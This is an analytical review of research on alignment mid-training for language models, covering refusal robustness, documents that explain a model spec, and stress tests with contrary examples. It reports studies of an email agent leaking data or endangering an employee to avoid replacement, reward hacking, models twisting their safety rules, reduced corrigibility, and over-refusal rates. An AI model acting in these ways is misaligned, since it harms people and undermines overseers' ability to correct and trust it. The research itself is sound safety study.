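A harder test would use unfamiliar data, a neutral system prompt and no reasoning about consequences. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, ordinary chemistry examples undid many refusals. The choice of harmless examples matters too. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) weakened the safety of three models by fine-tuning them to answer harmless requests that they initially tended to refuse. General instruction sets such as Alpaca probably contain few such requests.

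### Reinforcement learning without a safety reward

Zhao and colleagues also trained the two smaller models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Qwen3-32B scored eight replies to each prompt. One version of the training used 5,000 prompts split evenly between safety and general tasks. The other used 5,000 general prompts and gave no reward for safety.

With mixed prompts, the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model finished 5.9 points ahead of the untreated one on safety and 4.0 points ahead on general tasks. With only general prompts, the untreated model's final safety score was 13.2 points lower than with mixed prompts, while the mid-trained model's was 1.4 points lower. This left the mid-trained model about 18 points ahead on safety. The results don't include a comparison with *Safety Pretraining* or *Alignment Pretraining* data.

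The 13.2 points that the paper calls a "safety drop" are the difference between two runs at their ends, so they don't show that the untreated model became less safe during general-only training. It may even have become safer, because the mid-trained model's lead in ASR was 27.5 points before reinforcement learning.

Other work suggests that reinforcement learning can be gentle on refusals even without special preparation. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested Qwen2.5 models trained to solve mathematics or coding problems that a program could check. Across five safety benchmarks, the models kept their safety or improved on it. The paper also gives a theoretical reason. Suppose a model can take different reasoning paths, with a chance of success $g$ and a chance of a safe answer $s$ on each. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving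 away from the original model, the best policy changes the average safety on a prompt by

$$\Delta_{\text{safety}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},\qquad w=e^{g/\beta}$$

where the averages are over the original model's paths. If success and safety are independent, the change is zero.

This formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training it to earn high ratings from a judge on general tasks could therefore still affect how it answers harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues also base rewards on a judge's ratings, which are less objective than checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Their results are encouraging, but training on 5,000 prompts at a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is a fairly mild test.

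### Which parts matter

The structured documents add little as training text. Removing them from the full blend changed the average ASR across the three fine-tuning mixtures from 9.2%, 5.9% and 3.9% to 9.9%, 5.5% and 4.2%, in order of model size. Nearly all the benefit comes from the chat-format reasoning and answers.

The researchers also removed one component of the reasoning at a time. For the 4-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, removing consequences raised the ASR across all nine tests from 8.0% to 12.3%, removing intent raised it to 10.7%, and removing knowledge raised it to 9.0%. The increases came mostly from jailbreak tests. Removing knowledge or consequences also lowered general scores by 9 to 13 points, but only because multiple-choice scores fell sharply. GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores stayed about the same or rose, so the models may have become worse at stating a choice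 in the expected form.

Direct supervised fine-tuning on the mid-training reasoning left the 4-billion-parameter model with a 22.8% attack success rate, while mid-training on the same reasoning lowered it to 7.5%. Zhao and colleagues credit the mid-training stage, but both versions start from the same base model, so the difference must come from training details, such as whether the loss includes the user's prompt and the number of passes through the data. It isn't obvious why these would have such a large effect.

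The style of the refusals might also explain some of the retention. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) attributes part of the fragility of safety training to fixed refusal targets, but the refusals in this blend vary with the request and explain the particular harm. Researchers could separate the effect of refusal style from that of shared reasoning by training one model on these refusals and another on short standard ones, with the same general data for both.

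### Does the trade-off shrink?

The best test of the trade-off comes from Zhao and colleagues, who varied the share of unsafe prompts while keeping the amount of data fixed. They used the 4-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning. They averaged scores on three safety tests and three general ones, and used XSTest to measure how often the model refused harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Unsafe prompts | ASR | Harmless requests refused | General score |
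|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6 | 1.1 | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 9.7 | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19.4 | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7 | 34.9 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 88.0 | 45.0 |

Replacing a quarter of the general prompts with unsafe ones greatly reduced harmful compliance without lowering the general score or noticeably reducing skill in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. But general data alone had already raised the general score from 48.3 to 80.2, so the results don't show that learning safety makes a model better at other tasks.

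The trade-off remains for requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful. At the 25% share, the model refused nearly nine times as many harmless requests as it did with no unsafe data. The main general average doesn't reflect this increase because it excludes XSTest, the benchmark that measures it. The paper also gives no over-refusal scores after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where some of the low attack success rate (ASR) could come from refusing too often.

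Zhao and colleagues exclude benchmarks that share a source with the training data from their main averages. They also say they removed all test questions from the training data, but they report about 9,000 GSM8K prompts, which is puzzling because that dataset's training set has only about 7,500. They acknowledge that they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and couldn't cover every domain, language or kind of interaction. They don't discuss how much of the early gain comes from learning the chat format, or how Qwen's own reasoning stage might have affected the results.

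The safety tests also measure only whether a model gives harmful help in a single reply of up to 512 tokens. An AI agent using tools may have to notice harm that becomes clear only after several steps, or choose between finishing a task and staying within its permissions. Reasoning about consequences might help in these situations, but the experiments don't test whether it does.

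## Documents that explain the values a model should hold

A set of example conversations usually fits more than one value. If the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie in every example, a model trained on them could learn to favor cheap things, American things or just cream cheese. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling which value the model learns before fine-tuning starts, by training it on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's written statement of how it should behave. These documents explain the reasons behind the examples used later in fine-tuning.

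*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes documents of this kind as creating behavioural "priors", and the word suggests a simple way to picture the idea. Suppose two values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, could both explain the fine-tuning data $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(v_1\mid D)}{P(v_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid v_1)}{P(D\mid v_2)}$$

If both values fit the examples equally well, the last factor is 1, and the examples don't change the odds that the documents produced. A network doesn't calculate these probabilities, so this is only an analogy. But it implies that documents should matter most when the examples are ambiguous, and less when there are enough examples to tell the values apart.

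There is some evidence that documents on irrelevant topics work just as well, and that a model can endorse the intended lesson and still generalise in another way. Either finding, if it holds, would seriously weaken the case for training on documents that explain values.

The experiments below add a training stage to a finished open model and don't change its annealing blend. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also run trials on their own models.

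### Two values from the same cheese

Li and colleagues wrote two specs that justified the same cheese preferences, one on grounds of affordability and the other on grounds of attachment to American culture. They generated varied documents about each. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to break a spec into separate facts or values and write many documents that each support a few of them.

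Researchers trained one Llama 3.1 8B base model on each of two sets of documents, then fine-tuned both models on identical chat transcripts about cheese. The model trained on documents about affordability then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four training runs.

Other models were trained on the documents and had general instruction tuning, but were not trained on the cheese examples. They showed the intended values less strongly, so the documents alone don't account for the full effect. In terms of the formula, the examples make either value more likely than no value at all, and the documents determine which of the two the model shows.

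This case is deliberately easy because the specs explain the preferences that appear in the fine-tuning data, and none of the examples favours one value over the other. A real fine-tuning set is much larger, and some of its examples may conflict with the spec.

### Agents that may be replaced

The more serious test is for agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does something unethical to preserve itself or protect its goals. The model works as a company's email agent and reads messages indicating that it may be replaced. It has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

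For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and goal protection. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations, with no tools or long email chains. The Qwen models in this experiment had already been through post-training, so they were trained on the documents later than they would be in a normal training sequence.

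Training on the documents and then fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. The main baseline, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. This baseline was based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about its spec before answering.

Li and colleagues write that neither the documents nor fine-tuning alone works nearly as well as the two combined. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5 but less clearly for Qwen3, where fine-tuning with reasoning removed about three-quarters of the misalignment by itself and adding the documents halved what remained.

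The documents also made written reasoning less necessary in fine-tuning. Both models did better when trained on the documents and then fine-tuned without reasoning than when fine-tuned with reasoning but no documents. This could be useful because developers want to read a model's reasoning for warning signs, and training the reasoning directly may make it less trustworthy.

The agent test has a different format from the fine-tuning data, but it covers the same subject the spec was written to address. The results therefore show that what a model learns from documents and short chats can carry over when it acts as an agent with tools. They are weaker evidence that a general spec would make a model behave well in dangerous situations the spec never mentions.

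Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. On Qwen2.5, models that had read the documents needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a given misalignment rate. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These ratios don't count the text in the documents. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, 80,000 conversations contain 40 million tokens, about as much text as the documents. The documents may therefore mostly reduce the number of demonstrations needed rather than the total amount of training text, which could still matter if good demonstrations are hard to make.

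The advantage shrank as the number of examples increased, as the formula would predict. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods reached nearly zero misalignment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might add little to a long post-training run on reasoning. They can't tell from this test, because a model that already scores near zero has little room to improve. The scaling results also come from only one training run at each size.

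### Rules, subrules and reasons

Developers disagree about whether a spec should rely on explicit rules or explain the values behind them. Li and colleagues associate the first approach with OpenAI's Model Spec and the second with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. To compare them, they wrote three specs around the same five rules:

- The plain version states each rule and what it requires.
- The explained version adds the reasons for each rule.
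- The detailed version divides each rule into many subrules and is as long as the explained one.

An experiment compared a list of rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules with subrules, using the same amount of training data for each. Adding either reasons or subrules lowered the misalignment rate, so the experiment doesn't show that explanation is the only way to improve a list of rules.

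Giving reasons had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify doing harm. The table shows how often this happened, in per cent.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rules | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

Explaining a rule's purpose may make it harder for a model to twist the wording. The difference for Qwen3 is small, though, and each of the three specs contains only five rules. Developers writing a spec that covers hundreds of situations might have to choose between explaining a few rules well and covering more cases.

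### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose a value that developers mostly neglect, which makes it easier to separate the documents' effect from the effect of ordinary safety training. They used about 3,000 synthetic documents, including policy memos, technical reports and case studies, and used a template to vary the institution, subject area, document type and style of argument.

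The documents present concern for animal welfare as part of competent work and never tell the reader to care about animals. They claim that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other species. To sound authoritative, they include made-up statistics, some attributed to real institutions, which is awkward because the model is also supposed to be honest.

The researchers trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For comparison, they trained another copy of the same model on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions and tested them with ANIMA, which has 26 questions about situations such as moving a colony of urban foxes. Another language model graded the answers. Scores are in per cent.

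| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents' lead shrank from 36 points to half a point. Forgetting explains only part of this, because the other model's score rose by 11 points without any more training on animals. ANIMA seems to measure skill at answering as well as compassion, since training the untuned base model on 5,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction set raised its score from 10.2% to 20.4%.

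The large initial gap is also hard to attribute to the format, because the model trained on documents learned from 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). The other model had fewer because only the answers counted towards its loss.

A better control used documents about urban density, generated in the same way. After training on 2,700 documents and then 5,000 ordinary examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. So the animal documents had an effect that survived this much fine-tuning, though it was apparently no more durable than the effect of questions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that the effect of documents is more robust to later tuning, which their figures support at 2,500 examples but not at 5,000.

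The effects of the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* survived fine-tuning better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this is because Tice and colleagues trained base models, while they started with a model that was already instruction-tuned. But fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments that started from the base model. The amount of data may be a better explanation, since *Alignment Pretraining* used 500 million synthetic tokens even when it added the documents late in training.

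The model trained on animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than the urban-density control did, although the documents hadn't covered people. But it deferred less to users and was more reluctant to accept changes to its values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say this suggests that the documents made it less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct it. However, its score on a standard corrigibility benchmark barely changed, from 0.365 before to 0.367 after.

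The grading is another weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and judged the answers, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh had not yet checked its judgments against human experts' judgments. When they compared documents from three generators, Gemini's produced the highest score, 46.7%, against 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. They attribute this to Gemini's broad training, but the judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

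### An invented word for unsafe behaviour

Some fine-tuning data teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. Inoculation prompting tries to separate them by adding an instruction such as "give dangerous advice" to the bad examples during training. Because the model has already learned what the instruction means, it can link the bad behaviour to the instruction, and it misbehaves less when the instruction is absent.

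In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same effect with an invented word, added to the model's vocabulary as a single new token. The word had no earlier associations, and a developer could block the model from ever producing it. The documents use it to name a kind of quarantine, a training mode in which researchers deliberately draw out unsafe behaviour to study it. The AI systems in the documents behave badly only in this mode.

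Most of the documents are transcripts of such misbehaviour with a researcher's commentary. One shows an AI telling a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen, followed by a note that outside the special mode it would have recommended emergency care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed behaviours and document types, and Hermes 4 70B, an open model, wrote and revised a document for each combination.

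The main experiment used the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, and had four steps:

1. Train on 300 million tokens of documents and 300 million of replay.
2. Fine-tune on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the word.
3. Fine-tune on 18,447 conversations with dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, using a system prompt that contains the word.
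4. Test the model without the word.

The replay came from the formal-logic part of Nemotron's pretraining data, so it was a narrow sample of what the model had learned.

After the third step, a control model with the same system prompts but no documents gave risky advice in 49% of tests and was misaligned in 41% of broader tests. With documents covering all three types of unsafe behaviour (risky advice, rogue AI and misuse by people), the rates were 21% and 17%. The model trained with these documents still picked up harmless features of the dangerous answers, such as being written in German or Shakespearean English, and used them elsewhere.

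Ordinary inoculation prompting did better still on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. It also carried over some of the harmless styles more fully. It needs no documents or extra training stage, so these results give developers little reason to switch from it.

In reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice, every run with the combined documents stayed close to zero misalignment outside the special mode, while at least one run with inoculation prompting failed. But when the reward also covered formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. The models trained on documents partly learned to associate misbehaviour with the formatting, and became more misaligned when a test question included similar instructions.

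#### What the word came to mean

The special mode was not fully separate from normal use. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the new token with ordinary English, telling the model that it was in "sandbox", "simulation" or "quarantine" mode.

| Model and system prompt | Risky advice (%) | Broader misalignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, ordinary prompt | 21 | 17 |
| Documents, "sandbox" | 38 | 27 |
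| Documents, "simulation" | 43 | 33 |
| Documents, "quarantine" | 51 | 37 |
| No documents, ordinary prompt | 49 | 41 |

Including the word "quarantine" in a prompt removed nearly all of the protection, even though the researchers had kept the ordinary English word out of the documents. None of these prompts made the model misbehave before it was trained on dangerous advice. Developers can block a single token, but they can't stop users from mentioning a simulation.

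The researchers also tested whether the documents' content mattered. In three alternative sets of documents, the invented word made an AI talk about baking, made it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. If the documents work by explaining away unsafe behaviour, these alternative sets should have given no protection. On average, they still lowered risky advice by 9 points and broader misalignment by 13, compared with 32 and 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour.

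On the broader tests, about two-thirds of the benefit came without any explanation of unsafe behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that just learning about a special context may limit how far a model generalises from training in it. Content mattered more in reinforcement learning, where all three alternative sets failed to prevent misalignment from spreading.

More documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, 10 million tokens had little effect and 300 million worked best, with rates of 26% and 19%. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose to 38% and 26%. This may be because models learn the bad behaviour in a document more readily than the condition attached to it. The method also worked inconsistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and on a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced broader misalignment but not risky advice. The researchers tuned the settings only for the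 120-billion-parameter model, so these results don't show a trend with model size.

### Dose, cost and persistence

The three projects used very different amounts of text. A dash marks a figure that Li and colleagues leave out of their summary.

| Study | Documents | Replay share | Capability cost | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens in the agent tests | – | – | Helped with up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, but the gap closed on Qwen3 when they included reasoning |
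| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 3,000 documents, 5.12 million tokens | None reported | No clear change on HellaSwag (77% before, 79% after) | After 5,000 examples, 11 points above the urban-density control but level with questions and answers |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 300 million tokens | 50% | No large loss across eight benchmarks | Survived 200,000 ordinary conversations, then partly limited the effect of unsafe training |

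These documents would make up about 0.04%, 0.005% and 0.3% of a 100-billion-token annealing blend, so they would displace little mathematics or code. It's less clear whether they would still work when diluted that much. Tice and colleagues' documents were less effective after post-training when spread through a blend than when concentrated in an extra stage.

The capability results rule out severe damage but not small losses. The HellaSwag scores have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the test doesn't cover mathematics or code. O'Brien and colleagues tested much more widely, including on mathematics and science, but mainly to check that general damage didn't explain the safety results.

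None of the three studies tested persistence at the scale of a commercial model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the standard post-training for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron uses 7 million examples with reasoning, which is 35 times as many conversations as they used and nearly 90 times as many as the largest set in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Associations the model already has

Models have few existing associations with cheese preferences or invented words that could interfere with the documents' effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tried a harder case, reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways, perhaps because they associate cheating with being a bad character.

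Jose and Stastny added mid-training documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable flaws. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking, so the documents seemed to have worked. But the models still showed strong emergent misalignment once they had learned to hack. Inoculation prompting prevented this misalignment in the same setting.

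This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the idea, because the models could express the intended view without generalising in line with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably steer later training when they add a new association, but do not easily replace an old one.

This explanation fits the agent results less well. A model trained on the web has presumably read many stories about AIs that resist being shut down, yet Li and colleagues' documents still helped. One difference is that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of the good behaviour the documents recommended, while Jose and Stastny rewarded bad behaviour and relied on the documents to limit what the model learned from it. Documents may be better at extending good behaviour to new situations than at containing bad behaviour, which would also fit O'Brien and colleagues' mixed results.

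A small change to the cheese experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could write documents that attribute a preference for cream cheese over Brie to a love of luxury, which contradicts the model's existing associations with the two cheeses. If the fine-tuned model then chose expensive art and clothes, that would mean documents can override at least a weak existing association when the examples are harmless.

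## Stress tests of alignment documents

In the cheese and email-agent experiments, the fine-tuning examples agreed with the documents. Real post-training data may include examples that reward the wrong behaviour, and will leave out many situations that matter. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues deliberately created both problems. They found that documents can determine which of two motives a model adopts, but that a few contrary examples usually reverse the result. A separate, more speculative worry is that invented documents could make more capable models distrust their developers.

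### Choosing a crew by rule or by price

The main test takes place in an invented shipping world, where an AI clerk assigns trade runs to crews. One possible motive, called Coin, is to maximize profit by choosing the crew with the lowest quote, since the payment for a run is fixed. The other is to follow the Charter, a set of rules that shares out work fairly and never mentions price. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has done fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run requires. The clerk picks the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. It breaks ties by the longest time since a crew's last run, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry rank.

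One fine-tuning example describes a run of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest charges a fee of 40 coins, 20 per sailor per day, and 65 for its specialty, so its price is

$$40+20\times3\times5+65=405$$

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510 coins. Kest is also the only one of the five crews with enough skill, so both motives favour Kest and the example is ambiguous. If Kest's fee rose by more than 105 coins, Coin would favour Uvara while the Charter still favoured Kest. By changing prices like this, the researchers could make the motives agree or conflict.

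Some models were trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, others on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and control models only on ordinary text. Both sets of documents consisted of manuals, incident reports, memos and similar paperwork, and followed the same plan of titles and formats. About half of each set worked through specific cases, and the rest only described the clerks' practice.

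The main base models were Gemma 3, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion. All were finished base models, so the documents were added in an extra training stage. The amount of document text ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, mixed 1:1 with replay from Olmo 3's mid-training data. Each document appears four times in these totals, so 190 million tokens of document text include only 47.5 million tokens of unique text.

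The researchers then instruction-tuned each model on 100 million tokens of general data, followed by 8,192 examples of crew assignments. They tested the models on new assignments where the Charter and Coin conflict.

### The effect of 164 contrary examples

After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples alone, GLM followed the Charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the Charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been trained on the Coin documents. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) were replaced with ones in which the clerk breaks the Charter to save money, the Charter model followed the Charter 13% of the time.

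The table shows how often each model followed the Charter, in per cent.

| Base model | Document tokens | Ambiguous examples, control | Ambiguous examples, Charter documents | 2% contrary, control | 2% contrary, Charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 22 | 65 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 43 | 75 | 10 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 37 | 90 | 5 | 13 |
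| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | – | 89 | – | 17 |

When the contrary examples were included, the documents had no clear effect on either Gemma model. Using five times as much Charter text raised GLM's rate by only 4 points.

Examples in favour of the Charter had a similarly large effect. When 2% of the examples showed a clerk choosing the Charter's crew over a cheaper one, control models that had never read the documents followed the Charter 65%, 85% and 77% of the time, in order of model size. The Gemma models did at least as well as their counterparts trained on the documents alone, but GLM did worse. A few hundred examples of the right choice may therefore help a developer as much as tens of millions of tokens of documents.

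Baines and colleagues' figures for GLM don't fully support their claim that the contrary examples reverse the preference in both directions. After training on Coin documents and 2% Charter examples, GLM still chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases and the Charter's crew in 38%. The control model, fine-tuned on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew in only 9% of cases.

Odds show more clearly how much of the documents' influence remained. In the Bayesian analogy for documents that explain values, the documents multiply the odds of one motive over the other, and later examples shouldn't change that factor. For GLM with ambiguous examples, the Charter documents multiplied the odds of a Charter choice over a Coin choice, relative to the control, by

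$$\frac{90/7}{37/55}\approx19$$

With 2% contrary examples, the factor was

$$\frac{13/82}{5/92}\approx3$$

If the factor had stayed at 19, the model would have split its choices about evenly between the two motives. It followed the Charter far less than that, so the contrary examples must have weakened the documents' influence as well as providing evidence against the Charter. The Coin documents kept much more of their influence in GLM, where the factor fell only from about 12 to 10. The Gemma models didn't show this resistance, and it isn't clear why GLM did.

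The strong effect of the contrary examples makes sense, because they have the same format as the test and the other 98% of the examples don't favour either motive. They are therefore the only fine-tuning evidence about what to do in a conflict, and a model that learns from its training should follow them. The danger is that a developer may not know such examples are in the data.

In another experiment, most of the documents' effect disappeared after GLM was fine-tuned on a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured Coin and 80% were ambiguous. This result is harder to explain as ordinary learning because the examples were evenly balanced between the two.

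Most of the results come from a single training run of each kind, but the controls give a rough idea of the noise. Four Gemma 27B controls, which differed only in how much ordinary text they were trained on, followed the Charter between 26% and 43% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning. A difference of 10 points could therefore easily be chance, but a fall from 90% to 13% is too large for chance to explain.

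### Stated and acted-on values

The GLM model fine-tuned on contrary examples was almost indistinguishable in conversation from the one fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples. The researchers quizzed both on the Charter, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed general questions that set a rule against profit, such as whether to give the next order to the supplier owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. The two models knew the rules about equally well and endorsed them at similar rates, but they mostly assigned crews differently.

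Jose and Stastny saw a similar gap with reward hacking. A developer who judged alignment documents by interviewing the model could miss this kind of failure.

The Charter may still have had some influence on the contaminated model. In the standard tests, the correct crew under the Charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew on average. When the researchers varied this premium, the model fine-tuned on ambiguous examples followed the Charter at a steady rate, while the contaminated model followed it much less often as the premium rose.

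Asking Gemma 27B to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the Charter by name, produced no significant improvement, but listing the rules in the prompt did. The model seems to have learned enough to talk about the Charter, but not enough to apply it reliably without the text in its prompt.

### Rules that the examples leave out

Developers also want documents to teach rules that post-training never demonstrates. To test whether they can, the researchers used documents that covered all seven crew-choice rules but left two of the rules, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, out of the fine-tuning examples. This time, every example followed the Charter, even when a cheaper crew was available.

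All the models, including those that had not been trained on the documents, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the other two rules, the documents raised the success rate from 19% to 53% for GLM and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 27B. GLM's gain is substantial, but following a safety rule about half the time provides little protection. Gemma's gain is small enough that it might be noise.

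Many of the documents worked through cases using the missing rules, so even these gains did not come from explanation alone. When the researchers replaced those documents with purely descriptive ones, the gains shrank for both models. They report that the gain was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but it is unclear whether these figures are the fraction lost or the fraction left.

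A related experiment with Gemma 12B gave a clearer result. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the usual documents raised the rate of Charter choices from 22% to 65%. Documents without worked cases raised it only to 37%, so about two-thirds of the benefit depended on the worked cases. The documents without worked cases still contained some examples, such as a sample memo that compares a crew with three deferrals to a crew with one, so pure explanation might have raised the rate even less.

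This affects how developers should interpret other successes. The scenario documents that Tice and colleagues used also contain demonstrations, in the form of articles and stories, so their success doesn't show that a model can infer good behaviour from a description of principles.

#### A fictional version of Python

The researchers ran a second test on coding rules, using documents about an invented language called Python 4. Every line ends with two semicolons, functions can't return values, and Booleans can be true, false or "Perhaps". The fine-tuning data demonstrated four of the language's rules and left out four others, such as writing AND and OR in capitals. About a tenth of the examples were ordinary conversations. The table shows the percentage of the time that models used the rules before fine-tuning and after 256 and 1,024 examples.

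| Base model | Document tokens | Demonstrated rules | Rules left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 16 → 81 → 83 | 48 → 25 → 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 39 → 91 → 88 | 60 → 59 → 24 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 76 → 90 → 91 | 75 → 68 → 50 |

Fine-tuning made every model worse at the rules that the fine-tuning data left out. GLM declined least, but it is the largest model and was also trained on the most text, so these results can't separate the effects of size and amount of training text.

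The decline surprised Baines and colleagues. It may have happened because they had sorted the training solutions so that none used the missing features. Hundreds of programs without capitalised Booleans may have taught the models that Python 4 programs don't have them. Post-training data could weaken a value in the same way if it covers many situations but consistently avoids those where the value matters.

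Overall coding scores initially hid the problem. Models solved more of the problems designed around the missing rules, which looked like generalisation, but almost all of these solutions were workarounds. For example, a model might multiply two matrices by processing nested lists instead of using the language's built-in operator. Alignment tests that score only outcomes could mislead in the same way, because a model can reach an acceptable result without using the principle the developer meant to teach.

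### Reinforcement learning

The documents had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning. For this test, the researchers trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on documents, then added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned model. In the full results, after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. The main text reports a 34% gain, which doesn't match these figures.

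After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments without written reasoning, the Charter model was only 8 points ahead, and both models preferred the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the documents produced a moderate gain before reinforcement learning, which shrank slightly during training. The Charter model often used the rules to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting the documents exactly, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It is not yet clear whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

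The model's existing habits may explain this result. Before any training on assignments, this Charter model chose the cheapest crew in 32% of cases and the Charter's crew in 26%. Ambiguous assignments reward both choices equally, so reinforcement learning could have amplified the more common one. The control had been trained on less text, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

The safety behaviour in Zhao and colleagues' experiments held up better under reinforcement learning, but their blend had taught it through direct examples. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, did somewhat better on the Python test. Its use of the missing rules rose during reinforcement learning but levelled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

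### Repeating the cheese and agent tests

Baines and colleagues also repeated two experiments in which Li and colleagues used documents about a model spec. For the cheese experiment, they trained six open models and measured whether the documents and cheese examples together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A larger combined effect would mean that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples.

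Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the combined effect was +0.160 for pro-American values and −0.040 for affordability. Mistral's Nemo showed roughly the reverse, with +0.010 and +0.199. Three models became more pro-American when trained on the documents without the cheese examples than with them. The researchers fairly call the effects small and inconsistent, although none was clearly negative.

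The documents did better in the agent experiment. The researchers replaced part of the fine-tuning data with responses that opposed the spec. For Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2% of the data raised the misalignment rate from 6% to 31% in a model trained on the documents and from 44% to 65% in one that wasn't. The documents thus still lowered the rate by 34 points with the contrary examples, compared with 38 points without them.

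A larger share of contrary examples canceled the benefit relative to the original model. When 20% of the examples opposed the spec, the rate with documents reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original 51% only when the share reached 80%.

These results make the method look less robust than the original paper did. A graph in that paper starts at about 50% misalignment with no contrary examples, which would leave little room for contrary examples to make the model worse. But the paper reports 5% elsewhere for what should be the same condition, and the released model scored 3% on retesting. However, Li and colleagues hadn't released their contrary examples, so Baines and colleagues had to generate their own, which may have been more effective.

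The difference from the shipping task probably comes from the other 98% of the examples, which showed the behaviour the documents recommended in the agent experiment but were neutral in the shipping task. If so, documents are most fragile when post-training gives no clear evidence about the intended motive, which is also when developers most need them.

### How well the tests match real training

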